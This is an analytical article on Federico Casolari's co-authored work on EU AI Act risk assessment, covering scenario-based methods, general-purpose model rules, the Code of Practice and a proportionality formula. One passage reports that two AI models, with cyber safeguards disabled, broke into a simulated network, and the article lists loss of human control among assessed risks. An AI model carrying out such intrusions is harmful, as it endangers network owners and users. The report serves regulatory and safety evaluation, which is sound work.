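# Federico Casolari on risk assessment under the EU AI Act and generative AI in EU law

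## Casolari's work and the AI Act's risk categories

Federico Casolari is professor of European Union law at the University of Bologna and head of its Department of Legal Studies. Most of his writing deals with the EU's constitutional order, especially the division of powers between the Union and its member states and the duties they owe each other. Since 2021 he has also published on digital law, often with the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the legal scholar Claudio Novelli. Much of this work concerns the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act puts heavier duties on riskier AI systems and classifies their risk largely by the field in which they are used. Casolari and his co-authors argue that the classification should depend on the specific situation in which a system is used.

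### From constitutional law to digital law

Casolari studied law at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and took a doctorate in European law at Bologna in 2006. The curriculum vitae on the University of Bologna's *Federico Casolari* page lists two books he wrote alone, one (2008) on how international law enters the EU legal order and one (2020) on sincere cooperation, the treaty duty of the Union and its member states to help each other carry out their tasks. He returned to that duty in *The interaction between loyalty and solidarity in the EU legal order* (2025).

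Federico Casolari belongs to the University of Bologna's Centre for Digital Ethics and has published steadily on digital law, although the university's short profile, *Federico Casolari*, does not list it among his six current research fields, which range from constitutional law to disaster law. In 2021 he co-wrote an article on European digital sovereignty and another on auditing under the proposed AI Act. Articles followed in 2023 on the Digital Services Act (the EU's law for online platforms), a proposed directive on liability for AI, and the Data Act, which governs the data that connected devices produce.

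The Data Act article connects his two interests most clearly. In *The EU Data Act in context*, Casolari, Floridi and Buttaboni (2023) start from the Union's values-based approach to data and trace it to a constitutional idea, the Union's wish for strategic autonomy. They assess the law against the Commission's proposal and the positions of Parliament and Council, and compare it with the American and Chinese approaches. Casolari used the same starting point for the AI Act a year later.

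### Three joint papers and who wrote what

Three co-authored papers contain the arguments about AI risk and liability.

Novelli, Casolari, Antonino Rotolo, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi wrote the 2023 article *Taking AI risks seriously*, which adapts a model of risk from climate science to the AI Act. According to its contribution statement, Taddeo and Floridi wrote the overview, Novelli wrote the section that builds the model, and Casolari and Rotolo wrote the section that applies it to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. All five worked on the conclusion and approved the final text.

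The same five people wrote *AI Risk Assessment: A Scenario-Based, Proportional Methodology for the AI Act* (the 2024 methodology article), which develops the model further and adds a formula for weighing legal principles against each other. Its claims are best attributed to all five.

The third paper, *Generative AI in EU law* (2024, the generative AI article), has a different team of five authors, including Novelli and Casolari. It covers liability, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Casolari worked only on the liability section, with Novelli and Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina. The same five authors later wrote a handbook chapter on similar topics, *When EU Law Meets (Large) Language Models* (2025). Casolari's curriculum vitae lists that chapter without co-authors, but his university's repository lists all five.

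According to the documented division of work, Casolari contributed to the language-model illustration and the liability proposals. Calling the risk model "Casolari's model" would be a mistake because, although he is a named author, Novelli drafted the 2023 section that sets it out.

### The four risk categories

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Commission, the Council of the EU and the authors all present the Act as having four risk levels. These labels simplify the law slightly. The Act's chapters cover prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency duties, while "limited risk" and "minimal risk" are convenient names for what lies below the high-risk level.

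The highest category is unacceptable risk, and the Act bans uses of AI that fall into it. The standard example is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour or character and treats some of them worse because of the rating.

Most of the Act's provisions concern high-risk systems, a typical example being software that ranks job applicants. A company may sell such a system only if it meets a long list of requirements, including a risk management system that the company must document and keep up to date. A system can qualify as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It can also qualify if it forms part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. The Act exempts systems in the Annex III fields that pose no significant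 risk.

Chatbots are the usual example of limited risk, where the main duty is to ensure people know they are dealing with a machine. A spam filter poses minimal risk, and the Act attaches no particular duties to it. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, have a separate set of rules outside these four levels.

The duties fall on two main groups, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as developers (providers) and users (deployers). More exactly, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work; private, non-professional use does not count. With the recruitment software, the firm that builds and sells the tool is the provider, and the employer that screens applicants with it is the deployer. The job applicant, whom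 the rules are supposed to protect, is neither.

### Casolari's constitutional reading of the Act

In *A Constitutionally Oriented Reading of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a single-authored chapter in Mezzetti's *Science, Technology and Law* (2024), Casolari (2024) examines how the Act fits into the "constitutionalisation" of the EU's digital order, by which he means the gradual anchoring of digital policy to the Union's constitutional framework. He leaves the details of the risk rules to other commentators. Scholars usually study constitutionalisation through values and fundamental rights. Casolari also asks which powers the member states have given the Union and what part private companies play in governing.

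The political background includes two doctrines, strategic autonomy and digital sovereignty. Strategic autonomy began in foreign and security policy, where EU leaders invoked it in 2013, and then spread to nearly every field. Its basic idea is that the Union should be able to promote and protect its citizens' common interests and its own values. From about 2020 the EU institutions also spoke of digital sovereignty, the ability to lead in the digital era on European terms. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the heads of government extended the language to "European sovereignty" in general. Casolari calls the EU's digital sovereignty "self-proclaimed" and regards the doctrine of autonomy as not yet fully mature.

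Casolari finds the Act entirely in line with the human-centred approach that the EU institutions profess. By his count, its text mentions fundamental rights 105 times. This emphasis prompts his first doubt, about the Act's legal basis. The Union may legislate only where the treaties empower it to. For the AI Act it relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. Article 16 supports the parts on personal data. The Union has no general power to protect fundamental rights, but it must respect their protection as an aim and a limit when it uses its other powers. Casolari concludes that legislation under Article 114 should not focus primarily on fundamental rights, and that the AI Act therefore rests on a "reinterpretation" of the article in the service of digital sovereignty.

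Casolari acknowledges some support for the opposing view. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld a scheme that lets the Union withhold budget money from member states that breach the rule of law, and it held that the Union must be able to defend its values. Casolari reads the judgment as a hint that values can change the scope of a legal basis. But the Court added that this holds only within the limits of the Union's powers, which is the point in dispute. The wording of Article 114 also supports both sides. It requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers, which covers a good part of the AI Act, but it does not list fundamental rights. Casolari asks how far such rereadings can go before they undermine the treaties' division of powers, though he does not argue that the Act is invalid.

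His second doubt is about private companies. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, strike an appropriate balance when choosing safeguards, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. Public authorities normally make such judgments about fundamental rights. Casolari leaves open whether companies will make them well, and he worries that the arrangement could further strengthen the large technology firms, which would undercut the sovereignty the Union wants to assert. He also cites the opposing view of Pietro Dunn and Giovanni De Gregorio, who think the Act comes close to command and control because the law fixes the requirements and companies merely comply. Both descriptions seem partly right. The Act does fix the list of requirements, but the provider still makes the hardest judgment, which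 is whether the residual risk is "acceptable".

The chapter is in some tension with the 2023 article. In the article, Casolari and his co-authors complain that the Act settles the balance between competing values in advance and leaves too little room to revise it in individual cases. In the chapter, he worries that companies will have to do too much of the balancing. The two complaints are compatible if public bodies do the case-by-case work, and he and his co-authors do propose that national supervisory authorities construct the risk scenarios. If providers constructed them instead, the joint proposal would give companies more of the balancing that Casolari worries about in the chapter.

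A third criticism concerns what kind of law the AI Act is. Under the EU treaties, a regulation binds directly and in full in every member state, while a directive sets a result and lets each state choose the means. In 2023 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, described the EU regulation on screening foreign investment as "a kind of platypus" because it mostly authorised national measures and imposed few strict rules. Casolari puts the AI Act in the same category. Its application depends so heavily on private actors and many national authorities that he thinks one could regard it as a "quasi-directive", and he doubts that it creates a uniform standard. The comparison works better for enforcement than for content. The investment regulation let states choose whether to have a screening system, whereas the AI Act's bans and its duties for providers apply directly to companies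 across the Union.

Casolari's last concern is the Act's international reach. It applies to companies outside the EU, and the Council hopes it will become a global standard. Casolari points out that the treaties also commit the Union to strict observance of international law. He warns that the Union's ambition should not get in the way of international efforts, such as the United Nations resolutions on AI of March and July 2024 or the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. Once the Union concludes the convention, it will prevail over ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act. Casolari returned to the platypus theme in *Of platypuses, autonomy, and values* (2026), a chapter on the risks constitutionalisation poses to effectiveness and legitimacy. The chapter appears in *Regulating the Data-Driven Economy* (2026), a volume on EU and Chinese data law that he edited with Marina Timoteo.

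### Which version of the Act each paper discusses

The AI Act changed considerably before it was adopted and has changed again since, so a criticism that was fair in 2023 may not apply to the current law.

| Date | Stage of the Act | Work on this version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal | The 2021 article on auditing |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament approves its amended text | The 2023 article |
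| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt the Act, in force from 1 August 2024 | The generative AI article as published; Casolari's constitutional chapter |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force from 27 July 2026 | None of the three joint papers |

The 2024 methodology article is harder to place in the table. In his chapter, Casolari lists it among commentary that he says dealt largely with provisional texts. The generative AI article belongs to two stages. Novelli and colleagues' working paper, *Generative AI in EU Law*, is dated 14 January 2024, five months before the Act was adopted. The published version takes account of the Act's entry into force but still cites an "Article 52a" that existed only in the drafts.

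The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is the first substantial amendment to the Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment's most important effect is to delay some of the Act's duties. The National Law Review reports that those for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, due on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products covered by EU safety law moves back twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

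The delay does not extend to the other categories. The original bans have applied since February 2025. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment extended the list of prohibited practices from eight to ten, and that the two additions took effect on 2 December 2026. One of them covers "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The law firm Cobalt points out that the transparency duties for chatbots and similar systems have applied since 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, companies must therefore follow the rules on prohibited practices and limited-risk systems, but the high-risk regime, the part of the Act that the authors most want to change, does not yet apply.

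## Assessing risk by scenario, including for general-purpose models

In the 2023 article, Casolari and his co-authors argue that the AI Act attaches its four risk categories to the wrong thing. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by broad field of use, such as education, employment or law enforcement.
2. Within a single field, the risk varies with the system, the people it affects and the safeguards around it.
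3. One category for a whole field therefore misjudges many of the systems in it, and the rules come out too strict for some and too lenient for others.
4. The categories should attach to risk scenarios, meaning concrete situations of use. The same system could then be high-risk in one scenario and minimal-risk in another.

As part of the same argument, the authors object that the Act balances competing values in advance. In their view, it treats values such as privacy and equality as technical standards that a system either meets or fails. Compliance costs money, and they fear that Europe will lose useful systems if no one can relax the duties where the real risk is low.

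Their description of the Act is only partly right. They cite facial recognition and social scoring as examples of prohibited AI, but Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, list much narrower conditions, so these bans already depend on the situation. The ban on social scoring applies when the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. Police may use remote biometric identification in public places for a limited time in circumstances such as a terrorist attack.

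The list of high-risk fields fits the description better, although Parliament had softened it by the time the article appeared. Parliament's June 2023 text classified a system in a listed field as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk", and it required deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The authors welcomed both changes but complained that Parliament had given no method for either assessment and had confined both to high-risk systems. The adopted Act keeps an exemption for listed systems without significant risk, which answers part of the complaint that the categories can be too strict. It doesn't address the complaint that they can be too lenient, because the exemption can only move a system to a lower risk category. The authors show that fixed categories can misclassify systems, but they give no count of how often this happens.

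### The model from climate science

To assess a scenario, the authors borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC describes climate risk as the result of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, added response as a fourth determinant. They illustrate the four with the 2018 European heatwave, when railway lines buckled.

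| Determinant | Meaning | Railways in the heatwave | Examples for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | A source of possible harm | Extreme heat | Biased data, coding errors, an opaque model |
| Exposure | What the hazard could harm | How long the tracks stood in the heat | Health, privacy, equality, the environment |
| Vulnerability | What makes those exposed easier to harm | How much heat the rails could tolerate | Poverty, age, ill health, a lack of oversight bodies |
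| Response | Measures that change the risk | Limits on shipping, the alternative to rail, because rivers were low | Data protection law, human oversight |

Each determinant consists of drivers, which are single factors such as biased training data. Drivers can interact in three ways:

- **Aggregate:** independent drivers add to the overall risk without affecting each other, as when a system has a coding error and its operators also supervise it badly.
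- **Compounding:** drivers have a particular effect in combination. Data that underrepresent some group can do more damage in an overfitted model, one that has learned its training examples too closely to cope with new cases.
- **Cascading:** one driver sets off others. If nobody can see how a model reaches its outputs, its behaviour becomes hard to predict and then hard to manage, which can threaten security and privacy.

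The heatwave shows why interactions matter. Heat, drought and strong winds together led to wildfires that killed more than 100 people in the Attica region of Greece, and an analyst who looked only at heat would have underestimated the danger. The authors think the AI Act makes this kind of mistake because it covers the determinants of risk but not how the drivers within them interact.

The model's last two groups of risks are extrinsic and ancillary. Extrinsic risks come from outside the AI system and have their own determinants. In an example that Novelli and colleagues added in 2024, biased software misdiagnoses skin cancer in some patients while outdated law leaves it unclear who is liable, and together these problems make care more dangerous. Ancillary risks come from regulation itself. Banning an AI system gives up its benefits and may hold back innovation, and whatever replaces the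 system may be worse. The authors therefore want lawmakers to justify a rule by its net effect on all the values at stake, not only by the rights it protects.

### How far the climate analogy holds

The paper gives sensible reasons for comparing AI risk with climate risk. Both are hard to predict, arise from many interacting factors and depend heavily on who is affected and where. These similarities justify borrowing a checklist from climate risk assessment, but they aren't enough to justify borrowing its method of measurement.

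Simpson and colleagues found that climate researchers used more than a dozen terms for complex risk without a consistent framework, and they proposed three levels of complexity to organize the analysis. They give no general formula for adding up drivers and do not claim to. In their 2023 article, Casolari and his co-authors promise an estimate of the magnitude of AI risk but do not explain how to combine the drivers into one. They supplied a risk matrix for this a year later.

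Exposure is also harder to measure for AI. A flood analyst can count the houses on a flood plain, but Casolari and his co-authors mostly treat values such as equality and justice as what is exposed, and these have no natural unit.

AI hazards also differ from climate hazards such as heatwaves because a provider can reduce them at the source, by retraining a model or cleaning its data. A careless assessor could therefore count the same problem under two determinants, treating biased data as a hazard and weak data-quality rules as a poor response. Some AI hazards, unlike storms, also involve people who adapt, such as hackers who use an AI model to find the weakest part of a defence.

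The 2023 article also narrows the idea of response. For Simpson and colleagues, a response can raise risk as well as lower it. Growing crops for fuel, for example, may cut emissions but can also displace food crops. The 2023 article defines responses as measures that counteract or mitigate risk, and treats the harm done by regulation separately, under ancillary risks. This could obscure safeguards that fail from within, such as a human reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends. The reviewer looks like a response on paper but might only give false reassurance. In 2024 Novelli and colleagues acknowledged that responses may increase risk, which brings their model closer to that of Simpson and colleagues.

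### The language-model illustration

In the 2023 article, Casolari and Rotolo apply the model to a language model specialised in dialogue, with ChatGPT as the familiar case.

The hazard drivers are the opacity of the model, the size of its dataset, and poor or misused training data. When these compound, the model may discriminate. Exposure covers the legal values that the model could damage, such as copyright in the training data and the privacy of the people the data describe. An assessor has to balance these values against those the model is meant to promote.

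Vulnerability covers attributes that leave some people more open to discrimination or misinformation, including ethnicity, gender, wealth, age and education. The response drivers are standards for data quality, transparency, checks for bias and human oversight. One technical response is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the training data so that an attacker cannot extract personal information from the model.

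The last step considers risks from outside the model. Poor liability rules could make language models riskier and might even cause the AI market to break down. The authors weigh these against ancillary risks. Strict rules on training data or high barriers to entry may weaken competition, and a complete ban would give up benefits for society.

Casolari and Rotolo take many of these drivers from the draft Act, including a list of general principles for all AI systems, which did not become an article of the final law. The drivers are plausible, but the illustration lacks the kind of scenario the article argues for. It includes no user, place or task, and it does not end in a risk category. Its example of a value that language models promote is public safety, an odd choice for a general chatbot. Unless the system's purpose is specified, an assessor cannot tell which benefits to weigh.

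A better example appears in the generative AI article, where Novelli and colleagues compare two uses of language models in recruitment. One firm uses a model only to improve CV screening, and another lets a model conduct automated interviews. Both uses fall under employment, a high-risk field under the Act. Novelli and colleagues expect bias to be more common in the interviews and human oversight to be less effective there. In terms of the determinants, the exposed value (fair access to work) is the same in both cases, but the interviews combine a greater hazard with a weaker response. This contrast supports the claim that risk varies within a field, though they offer it as a judgement and cite no measurements.

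### Models without an intended purpose

Novelli and colleagues think general-purpose models need scenarios more than any other kind of AI. The Act ordinarily starts from a system's purpose. For recruitment software, the legislature can work out in advance which rights are threatened. But a language model can draft a poem or rank job applicants, and its developers cannot foresee every use. The authors reason that developers therefore cannot foresee the affected values either, so any category fixed in advance is arbitrary. They conclude that scenarios seem "the only way" to regulate such models in a granular way, and warn that treating all the models alike could hurt innovation.

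One weakness of this reasoning is that if the uses are unforeseeable, so are the scenarios, and a provider cannot write one for everything its customers might do. The argument works much better once a deployer has chosen a use, because the people affected and the safeguards are then known. But the Act's ordinary rules also apply at that stage. A company that builds recruitment software on a general-purpose model, for example, still has to deal with the high-risk category. It is harder to decide what to require of the model's provider before anyone has chosen a use.

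### The Act's tiers and the compute threshold

The legislature changed its approach to general-purpose models several times. According to Novelli and colleagues, early drafting treated these models as high-risk by default, and a later version based their classification on the application built on them. The final Act gives them separate rules, with duties that depend on the model.

All providers of general-purpose models must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines.

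Providers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download and use under a free licence, are exempt from the Act's documentation requirements. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary. The generative AI article wrongly presents technical documentation as their only remaining duty.

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, whether open or not. Their providers must also run tests that include deliberate attacks on the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and more capable models can have wider effects.

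Novelli and colleagues object that training compute gives only a partial view of a model's danger. Risk also depends on where people use the model, how its developers designed it and how well they trained it, and several models may interact and cause cascading failures. Novelli and colleagues also doubt the compute threshold, because they think models trained with a hundredth or a tenth as much compute, such as GPT-3 and Google's Bard, can be just as risky. They add that developers are learning to make smaller models that perform well, such as Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B.

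The GPT-3 example is weaker than it looks because it depends on what "risky" means. An old, small model can produce discriminatory or false output, but the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A biased small model may cause serious harm without posing a systemic risk in this sense, and if a company uses it to rank job applicants, the Act's high-risk rules are meant to address that harm. The trend towards smaller models is a better objection, because if developers can get the same capability from less compute, a fixed threshold will miss models it was meant to catch.

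Compute has a practical advantage because a provider can calculate it early, before anyone can observe how the model is really used. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's recitals, which state that training takes so much planning that providers should know before a model is finished whether it will pass the threshold.

The compute threshold is also not the only test of whether a model counts as posing systemic risk. The provider of a model above it can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A model below it can still qualify if tests or benchmarks show high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact,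 using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the annex in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Novelli and colleagues warn against "relying solely on FLOPs", which would be a stricter rule than the Act contains.

The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold, as the authors concede. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission calls it an initial threshold and expects the group of models with systemic risk to change as technology advances and society adapts. But this power helps only if the Commission uses it, and the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25. The flexible parts of the system, which require regulators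 to examine individual models, therefore matter more each year.

### A dangerous capability in every use

Some hazards are present however a model is used. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws has that ability whether a school uses it for tutoring or a bank uses it to draft letters. An assessor working from the school scenario would consider the pupils, their data and the teachers' supervision, and might reasonably rate the risk as low. That assessment would leave out an attacker with access to the same model.

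The British AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run.

The four determinants can describe such an attack. The hazard is the model's skill, the exposure is the networks within reach, the vulnerability is their outdated software, and the response is the model's safeguards and the network's defenders. But someone has to write this scenario before the model is released. The school has no reason to do it, and a national authority that waits for a concrete use may be too late. The provider can test the model, strengthen its safeguards or delay its release.

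For hazards like this, the law needs an assessment of the model itself. Scenarios remain useful for the school and the bank, but they cannot be the only way to classify general-purpose models. Context still affects the danger, because a provider that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and block requests, but loses most of that control once anyone can download the model.

### Risk scenarios in the Code of Practice

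The Code of Practice for general-purpose models combines the two approaches. Independent experts wrote it to help providers comply with the Act, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which deals with systemic risk.

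That chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits providers to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider develops scenarios in which it might occur and works out how the model could lead to the harm. The provider tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and then decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must reduce the risk before going ahead.

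Much of the authors' vocabulary has a counterpart in the Code. Its list of possible sources of risk includes dangerous capabilities, the number of users, the vulnerability of the affected environment and the level of human oversight. The Code also covers whether a risk can compound or cascade. These similarities are not evidence that the authors influenced the Code, since scenario analysis is a common tool in risk management.

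The Code also departs from their proposal. Its scenarios help a provider judge a model's systemic risk, but they do not move the model between the Act's four categories. For the four named risks, the provider must define risk tiers by the model's capabilities, so a harmless use does not lower the tier of a model with dangerous capabilities. The provider also constructs the scenarios itself, instead of a national authority, and reports to the Commission's AI Office, although the Code normally requires outside evaluators to test the model as well.

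The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, which raises the question of how much testing regulators may demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss what the EU principle of proportionality requires of the tests. They hold that risk usually depends on both the model and its context, and that a useful test must relate to a specific risk. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

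Their worked example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. One test, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the code that contains planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that a model would succeed in one. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and costs more to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and is the most realistic of the three, but appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

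## Turning a scenario into a risk category and testing the result

The 2024 methodology article adds two steps because a list of drivers does not show whether a system should be banned or left alone. The first uses a matrix to assign a scenario to one of the Act's four risk categories. The second uses a test from constitutional law to check whether that category is proportionate. Novelli and colleagues illustrate both steps with software that predicts whether a defendant in a criminal trial will reoffend.

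### From drivers to a category

The hazards lie mostly in the software and its data. As with language models, opacity and poor data can together lead to discrimination, here by making the software overestimate reoffending in certain demographic groups. The software may also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. If the people involved can see how the software reaches its predictions, they have a better chance of spotting biased data, which makes the same data less hazardous.

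The defendants are exposed, and so are legal principles such as equality, the right to a defence and culpability (punishment must follow personal guilt). These principles can conflict. For example, software designed to treat everyone alike may fail to account for a defendant's efforts at rehabilitation, which a judge ought to consider.

Vulnerability again depends on factors such as poverty and ethnicity, and defendants are more vulnerable if judges and lawyers trust the software too much and do not understand it. Besides the usual oversight and bias checks, the responses include rules against using indicators such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic or social background. The main risk from outside the system is unclear liability if a wrong prediction keeps someone in prison too long.

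The assessor reduces all this to two estimates. The likelihood of harm depends on the hazards and the responses, and its severity depends on the hazards, the exposure and the vulnerability. The matrix then gives the category:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
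| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

If the harm is serious, one step up in likelihood can move the software from the minimal-risk category to high-risk, skipping limited-risk. The software is minimal-risk at a likelihood of 19% and high-risk at 21%.

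Novelli and colleagues accept that people may disagree about individual cells, such as the one for a moderate harm that is 20–40% likely. The top left cell is harder to defend. It rates a 15% chance of major harm as limited risk, for which the main duty is transparency, while a 65% chance of light harm counts as high risk. For software that can prolong someone's detention, the 15% chance of major harm seems to belong in the higher category.

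Gasiola, Cen and Zufall argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach. On their reading, the legislature first asked how badly a use could interfere with fundamental rights and considered probability afterwards, if at all. An assessor who multiplies severity by probability can rate a rare but extreme harm as minor.

They also point out that the likelihood depends on which event the assessor considers. Suppose the software causes one unjust detention per 100 defendants, and this counts as a major harm. For a single defendant, the likelihood is 1%, so the software is limited-risk. For a court that uses it on 200 defendants, the likelihood of at least one unjust detention is about 87%, so the software is unacceptable. The 2024 methodology article does not specify which event to use.

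Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could exploit such ambiguities, a practice they call "risk hacking". For example, a company might collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

Novelli and colleagues never place the reoffending software on their matrix. They give no rule for converting drivers into a percentage or a level of severity, and they assume that the software poses an unacceptable risk, as the draft Act then provided. Their calculation therefore tests the draft's category and draws little on the scenario they built.

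### The proportionality test

The authors take the three-part test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy and consider it broadly in line with the one the EU Court of Justice uses to balance rights.

- **Suitability** rules out a measure that harms one principle without promoting any other. A ban on the software may cost some public safety, but it protects defendants, so it is suitable.
- **Necessity** requires the less intrusive of two equally effective measures. A ban would fail if strict safeguards protected defendants just as well.
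- **Proportionality in the narrow sense** compares the harm to one principle with the importance of satisfying the other. The greater the harm, the more important the other principle must be.

For the last part, the authors use a simplified version of Alexy's weight formula:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

Here x is the value that the software serves, public safety, and y is the value that the law protects from the software, culpability. The symbols mean:

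- **I** is how much the risk category interferes with x. An outright ban scores 16, the high-risk category 4, limited risk 2 and minimal risk 1.
- **C** is how important it is to satisfy y in this scenario: 16 for major, 4 for severe, 2 for moderate and 1 for light.
- **Wx and Wy** are the abstract weights of the two values, considered apart from the scenario and scored on the same scale.
- **W** is the resulting weight of x relative to y.

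A result above 1 means that the restricted value, public safety, outweighs the protected one. The paper's test still allows the restriction for any result from 1 to 4, although it would normally be expected to fail above 1. This is possible only because of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the British safety rule that efforts to reduce a risk must continue until the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the gain. A regulator may therefore give up more than it gains, as long as the sacrifice is not grossly disproportionate.

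Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would stop when costs equal benefits. The authors also think it fits the AI Act badly because it usually relies on market prices, which fundamental rights do not have. But ALARP has an uncertain place in EU law. The European Commission took the United Kingdom to court for using a version of the rule in workplace safety law, and the Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 without deciding whether the rule was compatible with the EU directive.

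The lower limit is more puzzling. Under the test, a result below 1 is a sign that the category may be too lenient. But a low result only means that the category imposes little burden compared with the importance of the protected value. A safeguard that imposed little burden and protected defendants completely would get a low score and fail, because the formula leaves out how well a category works.

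### Redoing the calculation

In the authors' example, I is 16 and the other three values are 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, which is just inside the accepted range, so the ban passes. But if I is 4, the value for the high-risk category, the result is 1, which also passes. The table gives the results for all four categories, with both abstract weights kept at 4:

| Risk category | I | Result if C is 4 | Result if C is 2 |
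| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable (ban) | 16 | 4, passes | 8, fails |
| High | 4 | 1, passes | 2, passes |
| Limited | 2 | 0.5, fails | 1, passes |
| Minimal | 1 | 0.25, fails | 0.5, fails |

The test can exclude categories, but it does not select one. When C is 4, a regulator may either ban the software or allow it with safeguards, which is the most important choice in the case. The necessity test could help, because it involves checking whether the safeguards would protect defendants as well as a ban would. The paper's example skips this test and goes straight to the formula.

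The result also depends on the scale, which uses the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 16 but skips 8 without explanation. If a ban scored 8 instead of 16, it would pass even with C at 2, because the result would be 4. The paper calls the range of 1 to 4 "reasonable" for the chosen numbers but does not derive it from anything.

The article contains several slips that make the example hard to follow. It gives the high-risk category a value of 16, although the value on its scale is 4. It introduces safety as the restricted value and then refers to legal certainty. Two earlier illustrations use the missing 8, and a later remark calls 2 a "light" value, although it is moderate on the scale. A reader who only changes 16 to 4 will get 1 instead of 4.

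A more serious omission is the factor in Alexy's own formula for how reliable the premises are, which the paper drops for simplicity. With AI, the evidence for I and C will often be weak, so this factor could matter as much as the others.

### Objections to the method

The most obvious objection is that rights have no common unit. The authors concede that nobody can fix binding numerical values for them in advance and that attempts to strictly rank the EU's fundamental rights have failed. They say they use numbers for clarity and that an assessor could use non-numerical comparisons instead. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can choose rationally between things that have no common measure.

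This reply works for the idea of balancing but not for the formula. Without numbers, an assessor can rank one harm above another but cannot say that it is more than four times as great. The formula was meant to define "grossly disproportionate", which becomes a matter of judgement again without numbers.

A second problem is cost. Casolari and his co-authors accept that detailed assessments could deter investment in the short run. To limit this, they suggest that the EU could list the main drivers for each high-risk field, companies could automate part of the work, and regulators could start with a small group of deployers. They expect savings in the long run because fewer systems would be put in too strict a category, but they give no figures for the costs or the savings.

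Assessments might also differ between countries, because the authors want national authorities to construct the scenarios. They answer that the Commission could set the main drivers and the abstract weights of the principles, and that the Commission and the Court of Justice would supervise the results. They think some variation is unavoidable if assessments are to take context seriously.

Common abstract weights would not achieve much uniformity, though. In the paper's example, the two weights are equal and cancel out, so the result depends entirely on I and C. If one national authority rates the importance of culpability as "severe" and another rates it as "moderate", the ban passes only in the first country.

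### The rights-based criticism

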